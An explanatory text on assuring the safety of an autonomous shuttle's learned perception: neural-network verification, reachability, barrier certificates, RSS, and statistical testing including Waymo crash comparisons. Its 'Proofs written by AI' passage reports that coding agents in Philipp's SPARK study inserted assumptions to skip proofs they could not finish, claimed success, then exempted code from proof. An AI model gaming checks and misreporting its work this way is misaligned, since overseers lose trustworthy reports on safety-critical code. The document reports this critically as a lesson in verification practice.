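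*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) draws on ASIL decomposition, which requires independent channels, but two large models may not be independent if they were trained on many of the same web pages. A conventional stop function or a fixed limit on a robot's speed and force avoids this problem when a simple sensor can detect the danger.

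## What formal methods can prove

Tests show how the shuttle's detector handles the images that the team has collected. Formal verification can also cover inputs that nobody has collected, because it is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a neural network N, the claim has this form:

for every input x in the set X, the output N(x) is in the set Y

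For example, X could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a nurse by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel, and Y could contain every output that reports a person. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### A proof by hand

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

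y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each part. Since a − b is between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) is between 0 and 1. The same holds for ReLU(b − a), so y is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak, because the method allows for both terms being 1 at once. That cannot happen, since b − a is −1 whenever a − b is 1.

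Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If a is greater than b, then b − a is negative, so the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. Otherwise, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and therefore never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation is the method of carrying ranges of values forward through a network. In branch-and-bound, the verifier splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, then calculates new bounds for each part.

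Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting that line in place of each ReLU gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel, so the proof needs no splitting. The best current verifiers calculate linear bounds like these on graphics processors and split only when necessary.

In the worst case, verifiers have to split very often. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve every logic puzzle made of true-or-false statements, which no known method can do. Verifiers are still useful because the bounds usually settle most of the ReLUs without a split.

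### ACAS Xu

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system whose 45 networks the MLEAP team also studied. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and the outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

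Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for monitors). While searching for a counterexample, it lets some ReLUs have the wrong output and corrects them one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. Often, it needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

The table gives some of the results.

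| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
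| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out faults between the tested points.

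### The 2026 competition

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit for each, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked for it are much narrower. An ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of the sky, while the properties for image networks mostly cover slight alterations of a single picture.

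| Network | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the same object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved |
| Indoor object classifiers | Same label after a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 millimetres | 93 of 100 proved, 6 counterexamples |
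| Small vision transformers | Same label after changes of up to 1 brightness step | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Same label after limited pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples |

The object detector is the closest match to the shuttle's, but its makers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification easier. One of the traffic sign networks correctly classifies 96 per cent of German test images, but no tool could prove anything about any of those networks, and small changes to an image were often enough to change its label.

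Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with small pictures of ten kinds of object, ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of the pictures correctly. One network trained for verification classified 83.5 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent would still be classified correctly after changes of up to 2 brightness steps. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures for a similar network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A detector that may miss only 0.1 per cent of people could not meet that limit with such a loss of accuracy.

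### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers are programs, so they have bugs too. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while a new tool called Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

Mistaken proofs are harder to catch than mistaken counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Its results on the transformer problems don't show whether those proofs were correct, because the problems' makers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

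A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and the competition's organisers want to require checkable proofs in the long term. Doing everything in a proof assistant, the kind of software mathematicians use to write general proofs, would be neater still, but Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down the network can crash one, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. A team therefore has to prove facts about the network in one program and facts about the vehicle in another, then make sure the two fit together.

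Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the shuttle's computer rounds every number, so a proven detection can still fail on board. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by treating the network as a program written in C, and provides 912 test programs with known answers for checking verifiers. A simpler precaution is to prove the result with a margin, for example that the score stays above 0.51 when the detection threshold is 0.50.

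### Networks in a control loop

Reachability analysis checks whether a vehicle stays safe as each network output changes the next input, which proofs about single outputs do not show. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and calculates every command the network could give in those states. From these it calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in a moment later. It then repeats the process, and the vehicle is safe if none of the sets includes a collision.

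Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a car with a neural network as its cruise control drives at about 30 m/s, roughly 80 to 100 metres behind another car that starts to brake. For the next five seconds, the network has to keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus however far the car travels in 1.4 seconds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved that it does in 3.2 seconds. The network is tiny and receives speeds and distances as numbers, not images. The proof covers only a braking command of 2 m/s² for the car in front, which is much gentler than an emergency stop.

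Another problem uses a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. A descending aircraft is about 130 feet above another and has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. With a pilot who always chooses the worst acceleration that the advice permits, CORA proved safety for the slowest of four rates of descent and found violations for the other three. With a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, it proved safety for two rates and found violations for the other two. Whether the same networks are safe thus depends on how pilots respond to their advice.

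The calculated sets have to be slightly too large so that they leave nothing out, and the excess can build up at each step. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's sets grew so large within 40 seconds that it could prove nothing. Training a network on sets of states instead of single states can also help. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network that steers a robot around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets.

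### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe without the need to follow it step by step. It is a function B of the system's state with three properties: B is zero or less in every starting state, B is positive in every unsafe state, and B cannot rise above zero while the system runs. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose the shuttle has its emergency brakes on and is d metres from a stationary person at a speed of v metres per second. A suitable function is

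B = v²/(2 × 3) − d

If the shuttle has enough room to stop, B is zero or less. If it touches the person while moving, d is zero and B is positive. While the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², v²/6 and d both fall at v metres per second, so B stays constant. A shuttle that starts braking with enough room therefore cannot hit the person. The monitor's trigger distance of 7.9 metres is the braking distance plus the distance the shuttle covers in the half-second before the brakes act.

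The proof depends on the assumed braking rate. If a wet road reduces braking to 2 m/s², v²/6 falls by only two-thirds of v each second, so B rises and the proof no longer holds.

A suitable function is hard to find for more complicated machines, so researchers sometimes train a network to act as the certificate and then verify it. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, for systems described by two to six numbers. Three tools solved all 12, proving six of the certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

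### The ACAS X proofs

ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, is what engineers call a hybrid system because it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as an order to climb. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved which positions and speeds ensure that an aircraft following a given piece of advice will avoid a collision. They then compared these safe regions with the lookup table of the version then under development, and found cases where the table's advice conflicted with their theorem.

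This proof addresses the outcome that matters, avoiding a collision, whereas the Reluplex properties address individual pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two to show that an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions. The 2015 theorem still depends on assumptions, such as how soon the pilot responds and how the other aircraft flies.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

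Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, applies similar reasoning to road traffic. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes that the rear vehicle accelerates at no more than a before it responds and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than b_f.

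Suppose the shuttle follows an ambulance, with both travelling at 20 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s², b_r = 3 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 2.8 + 0.1 + 6.1 − 1.9 = 7.1 metres. If the shuttle starts further back than this and brakes whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, it cannot hit the ambulance while the assumptions hold.

RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and people hidden from view. It guarantees only that a vehicle will never cause a collision, as the rules define causing one. The vehicle can still be in a collision, for example if a lorry hits the shuttle from behind.

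The assumptions about other road users can also be wrong. If the ambulance hits a bollard and stops instantly, the shuttle needs 9.0 metres to stop and has only 7.1, so it could hit the ambulance at up to 12 km/h. The team could assume instant stops and keep the longer distance, which adds only 1.9 metres at this speed. On a motorway at 31 m/s, with b_r raised to 6 m/s², assuming instant stops increases the gap from 38 to 98 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption that such models should include but does not set their values.

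### The specification problem

RSS takes the positions of other road users as given. If the shuttle's detector misses a person, there is no measured distance to put into the formula, so the most important thing to prove is that the detector finds everyone.

The detector's incomplete specification is an obstacle here too, because no known formula over the brightness values in a camera image means "contains a pedestrian". ACAS Xu does not have this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For image networks, researchers instead prove a much weaker property, that the network's answer stays the same when a given image is altered slightly. If the network misses a wheelchair user in the original photograph, such a proof would only guarantee that it also misses them in every slightly altered copy. If the person moves forward one metre, the image changes far more than the proof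 allows.

The National Academies committee concluded that such methods cover only very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so developers must rely on testing. The competition results weaken the objection about network size, but not the one about restricted kinds of change.

Even a property that people can write down may be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues checked whether the advice "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. They found it could in 35 of the 36 networks that gave a result. The developers later decided this was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, which meant the specification was wrong.

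Formal proof is attractive in aviation partly because coverage, a traditional measure of test quality, stops working for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron and so score 100 per cent. They list formal methods among the techniques that EASA is exploring as ways to show compliance. For now, however, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest of its software assurance levels, A and B, and the first edition of the industry standard ED-324 will cover only levels C and D.

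### Proving the monitor, or using a sensor model

Engineers can avoid the problem by verifying the monitor instead of the network, as in the Simplex architecture. They can prove that the monitor's code applies the brakes whenever the lidar data show anything solid in the path within 7.9 metres, and the barrier certificate shows that braking at that distance is enough.

This is the most useful proof available to the shuttle's team, but it does not change the lidar function's miss rate of 1 in 2,000. Someone in dark clothing may reflect too little laser light to appear in the data, and the shuttle will then not brake even if the code is correct. The proof rules out programming errors as a cause of misses, but the team has to measure the other causes by testing.

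The alternative is to describe the camera mathematically as well. In one competition problem, a learned image generator takes the distance to a car and four numbers that represent variation in the scene, and produces a picture. A second network uses that picture to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, so it is easy to specify that the estimate must be close to the true distance for every distance and scene in a given range. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and found counterexamples to 12. A similar problem, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, replaces the camera image with four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 of its properties.

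These proofs concern distances and positions, which is an advance on proofs about small pixel changes. But they cover only the images that the generator can produce. Four numbers cannot represent all the rain, shadows, clothing and wheelchairs on a hospital site, and the generator is also a learned component that someone has to check against real images. For the shuttle, a sensor model would be most valuable as a source of counterexamples, which the team could try to reproduce with the real camera.

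### Proofs written by AI

Monitors, brake controllers and the code that runs a neural network are ordinary software, and engineers have been able to prove such software correct for decades. They rarely did so because it took so much expert work, but AI coding agents have sharply reduced the work required.

The best evidence comes from security software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write encryption and communication programs in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for proof. A conventional program called GNATprove checked the work and reported any step it could not prove, and the agents revised until everything passed. The supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The programs total about 78,000 lines of code, nearly all written by agents, and GNATprove verified 49,280 separate claims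 about them.

The agents needed about six hours of supervision for one encryption scheme, whereas a junior developer had taken about six weeks on a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision, but bases this on a single comparison. For most of the code, the proofs show only that it will not fail while running, for example through an overflow or by reading outside an array. Only a few parts are proved to calculate the right result.

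The prover missed some faults. In one program, an agent swapped two values in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified their order, and the fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent program. An agent that could not complete a proof also cheated by inserting instructions for GNATprove to assume the missing facts, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents marked sections of code as exempt from proof. Banning exemptions is impractical because some code needs them, so a person has to review each one.

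Software that controls a vehicle has the same weakness, with more serious results. Suppose an agent writes the specification for the shuttle's monitor and leaves out the half-second delay before the brakes act. The trigger distance becomes 5.1 metres instead of 7.9, but the code matches the specification, so every proof succeeds. The shuttle would then hit a stationary person at about 15 km/h. One run at a dummy on a test track would reveal the mistake, as the exchange of messages did in Philipp's case. It would also catch faults introduced by the compiler, which translates the proven source code into the instructions the computer runs.

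AI has also begun to write the verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, and had no incorrect results. Its performance makes independent proof checkers more important, since the same kind of AI could now write the control software, the proof and the tool that checks the proof.

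The shuttle's team can therefore prove much more of its conventional software than it could a few years ago, and can repeat the proofs after every change. The main shortage is now of people who can read a specification and notice that half a second is missing.

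## Statistical evidence from tests and road miles

The team can prove that the shuttle's brake controller meets its specification, but it has to measure how often the camera and lidar miss people. It can do this by running the system and counting failures. A safe system fails so rarely that the count is usually zero, so the team needs to know how long a run without failures must last to provide meaningful evidence of safety.

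### The rule for failure-free testing

Suppose collisions happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the team makes the test so long that a system with a rate of r would get through it without a collision only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

For the shuttle's target of one collision per million hours, that means 3 million hours without a collision. A fleet of 100 shuttles running day and night would need almost three and a half years.

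The requirements on the two channels are much easier to test because they concern single demands. If a channel misses a proportion p of people, its chance of detecting n people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent after 2,995 independent demands for the camera (p = 1/1,000) and 5,990 for the lidar stop function (p = 1/2,000). At two demands an hour each, ten shuttles could complete the longer test in under two weeks.

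The 95 per cent is the chance that the test fails a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000, not the chance that a detector that passes is good enough. A detector that misses only 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would still fail a 2,995-person test that allows no misses about 78 per cent of the time. Allowing one miss at the same confidence level takes about 4,740 people. The team has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because extending a failed test gives a bad detector a second chance to pass.

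The test demands must also resemble those in service and be independent of each other. If the same 40 porters make most of the 2,995 crossings, the team has tested far fewer than 2,995 different cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a way to account for this dependence when assessing a run without failures.

The rule also shows that some official mileage thresholds are too low to establish that a vehicle meets a target like the shuttle's. Under regulations described in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company must test a light vehicle with a driver on board for 50,000 miles, or 10,000 miles if the vehicle stays below 25 mph, before it can get a driverless permit. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would cover 10,000 miles in about 800 hours. Even without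 a collision, the team could then claim only that collisions are more than about 270 hours apart on average. Testing to such thresholds can still reveal gross faults.

### Why the two small tests do not replace the large one

Even if both channels pass, the team cannot multiply the two limits to claim the required 1 in 2 million, because neither test measures how much the channels' misses depend on each other.

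Testing the dependence directly saves no time. The team would have to show that the camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people the lidar has missed, which takes 2,995 such people. Since the lidar misses 1 in 2,000, the team would have to observe about 6 million people to find them. At two people an hour, that again takes 3 million hours.

### Human-level safety and the older limit

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers would need about 5 billion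 miles to show the difference.

The first figure is now achievable. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the figure to 224 million miles, and Waymo's robotaxis have now driven further than that. But a company cannot get the evidence this way before it launches a service.

Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in 1993, pointed out that demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system. Littlewood and Strigini added that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. Confidence in very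 low failure rates therefore has to come largely from other evidence, such as the design and its verification.

### Adding engineering evidence to the count

Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. The assessor states a prior, which describes beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it as the results come in. But the method normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no engineer can justify all of those. When a test has no failures, the unjustified parts of the prior can determine the answer.

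Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For a test without failures, it assumes that a good system is only just as good as ε, and that a bad one is barely worse than the limit p that the assessor wants to claim, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After n miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is at or below p is at least:

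θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's question, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers:

| Confidence before the test that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in human-level safety |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| None stated (Kalra and Paddock's method) | 275 million |

Strong engineering evidence therefore replaces three-quarters of the driving, while weak evidence makes the method stricter than the simple rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the 90 per cent with a simple, verifiable safety channel behind the learned components and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

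With the same beliefs, the shuttle's team would need about 755,000 hours instead of 3 million. But those beliefs include 90 per cent confidence in a collision rate of one per 100 million hours, whereas the team's own calculation gives one per million even if the channels are independent. If the team could justify only 50 per cent confidence in one collision per 2 million hours, it would need 5.9 million hours. The method is more useful for the detector, because results on verification data can support a prior. A team that was 80 per cent confident of a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would need about 1,730 demands instead of 2,995.

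Confidence in a system after a failure should also depend on the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The distinction makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know which kind it was may regain confidence too soon. A good monitor might almost never make that particular mistake, so a single one would be strong evidence of a bad monitor. In the most sceptical version of their analysis, no amount of later success restores the lost confidence. The shuttle's log should therefore record missed people separately from needless stops.

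Classifying a stop can be hard because braking changes what happens next. If the shuttle stops and nobody gets hurt, the team still does not know whether it needed to stop. The team has to reconstruct what would have happened if the shuttle had not braked, usually in simulation.

### Testing the hard cases more often

Most road miles are uneventful, so a team can learn faster by choosing difficult scenarios. In the earlier example, the shuttle's sensors miss only people who are half hidden by parked vehicles, who make up 2 per cent of the total. The camera misses 1 in 20 of these people and the lidar misses 1 in 40. Both would miss the same person about once in 20,000 hours of service, but about once in 800 encounters in tests using only half-hidden people.

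If the team improved the channels, it would need about 120,000 failure-free encounters with half-hidden people, rather than 6 million ordinary demands, to show that the channels met the target. The smaller number is enough only if half-hidden people really make up 2 per cent of people on the site and the channels never both miss anyone else. If half-hidden people make up 4 per cent, the true collision rate will be twice the team's estimate. A list of scenarios that a vehicle has passed cannot be used to estimate a collision rate without figures for how common each scenario is.

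Importance sampling applies the same idea in simulation. The simulator generates rare conditions more often than they occur in reality, and the analyst reduces the weight of each failure to compensate. If half-hidden people are 2 per cent of those on the site and 50 per cent of those in the simulator, each failure involving one counts as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04 of a failure. More advanced versions use earlier runs to find the conditions where failures are likely, then sample those conditions more often. However, a situation that the simulator never generates contributes nothing to the estimate. If the simulator has no motorised stretchers, the calculated collision rate will be too low, and the analyst will see no sign of the error.

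### When to trust a simulator

Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles are valuable only if the software fails in the simulator when it would fail on the road. Realistic images are not enough to establish this, because a simulator may draw dark clothing convincingly for the camera but return too much laser light from it to the lidar.

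The shuttle's team could stage encounters with dummies on a test track, repeat each in the simulator, and compare which dummies each channel misses. With 300 half-hidden dummies, it could expect about 15 camera misses and seven or eight lidar misses, enough to reveal a large error in either sensor model. But it would expect only 0.4 double misses, and checking whether the simulator predicts their frequency correctly would take thousands of staged encounters. The team can still use the simulator to find failures and reproduce them on the track, but should be wary of citing it as evidence that double misses are rare.

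Simulated people also have to react plausibly. If they always step back when the shuttle approaches, the simulation will have too few collisions. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each of their simulation tools. The shuttle's manufacturer might state that its tool is valid in daylight and light rain but has no track data for fog.

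### Separate estimates for each situation

An average miss rate hides such differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy and night", and keeps a separate estimate for each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a vehicle without controlling it.

For each situation, the method counts successes (r) and failures (s), and expresses the result as belief and uncertainty:

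belief = r/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. With no data, the uncertainty is complete and the estimate is 50 per cent, but the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. If the vehicle cannot identify its situation with certainty, it divides the evidence among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if it calculates an 80 per cent probability of rain, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry one. The method then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

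Herd and colleagues tested this on a camera network that looks for people in single images from a large US driving data set:

| Situation | People in the images | Expected share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The network missed 17 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the pooled figure does not show. Herd and colleagues say this situation needs more data or a restriction on use. The restriction should come first, because a result this bad is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people.

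The combined and pooled estimates are both 65 per cent, but the combined one has 21 times the uncertainty because it accounts for situations with little test data. Labelling errors can undermine the method. When Herd and colleagues moved clear-weather results into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose. Fog had so little data that even a few wrong labels had a visible effect. The estimates also treat each person in an image as an independent trial, although people in the same image share the light and weather.

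CUBICS shows where evidence is missing but does not reduce how much a team needs. To show that the shuttle's detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 in each of eight situations, the team needs 2,995 demands per situation. If fog accounts for 1 per cent of operation, collecting the fog demands in service would take about 150,000 hours, so it would cost less to keep the shuttle parked in fog.

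### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo is the only operator that has driven enough miles without a driver, and published enough about them, for a detailed comparison with human drivers. It reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has published independent figures. Its July study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

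| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Study | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious enough to report to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |

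The first three intervals are calculated from the number of crashes, assuming the human rate is exact. The top row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts a crash in this row only after it has a police report confirming the injury, so late reports could raise the number. With five more crashes, the reduction would still be 86 per cent.

The two studies handle minor crashes differently. Robotaxi operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often do not report even crashes that injure someone. Waymo's study therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Teoh and colleagues instead read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes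 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22 per cent of them.

The choice of human benchmark can affect a safety comparison more than the robotaxis' own crash record does. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers by both methods, but the reduction is 90 per cent by the first and 76 per cent by the second, so a quoted percentage is hard to interpret without its benchmark.

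The IIHS results also vary by city and type of crash. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but the cars had driven very few miles there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Their estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. Waymo's larger data set has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

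Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

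### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo changed its software repeatedly while the miles accumulated, so the average describes no single version. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions when they study safety technology, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it assesses every release separately before use. More than a third of the miles do date from the first half of 2026. But an average over old versions cannot show that the next one is safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving an update needs. In their example, which starts from 69 million miles, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million. An assessor who is 80 per cent sure needs another 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

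Easier roads could explain part of the difference. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Both studies exclude human crashes on freeways. Waymo also adjusts for location within each city, which raises the human rate because dense districts have more crashes. It does not adjust for time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. The results are therefore good evidence about city streets in mild climates, but they provide very little evidence about freeways in winter.

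Waymo acknowledges that its cars have still driven too few miles to support conclusions about deaths. Over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, so the absence of any for Waymo could easily be luck. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid mistakes that people make, but the simulation didn't test for new kinds of crash that software might cause.

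Many driverless cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless-car crashes from all US operators with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those in the human sample. Counting only occupied driverless cars narrowed the gap by about 42 per cent. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is as large as its reduction in injuries.

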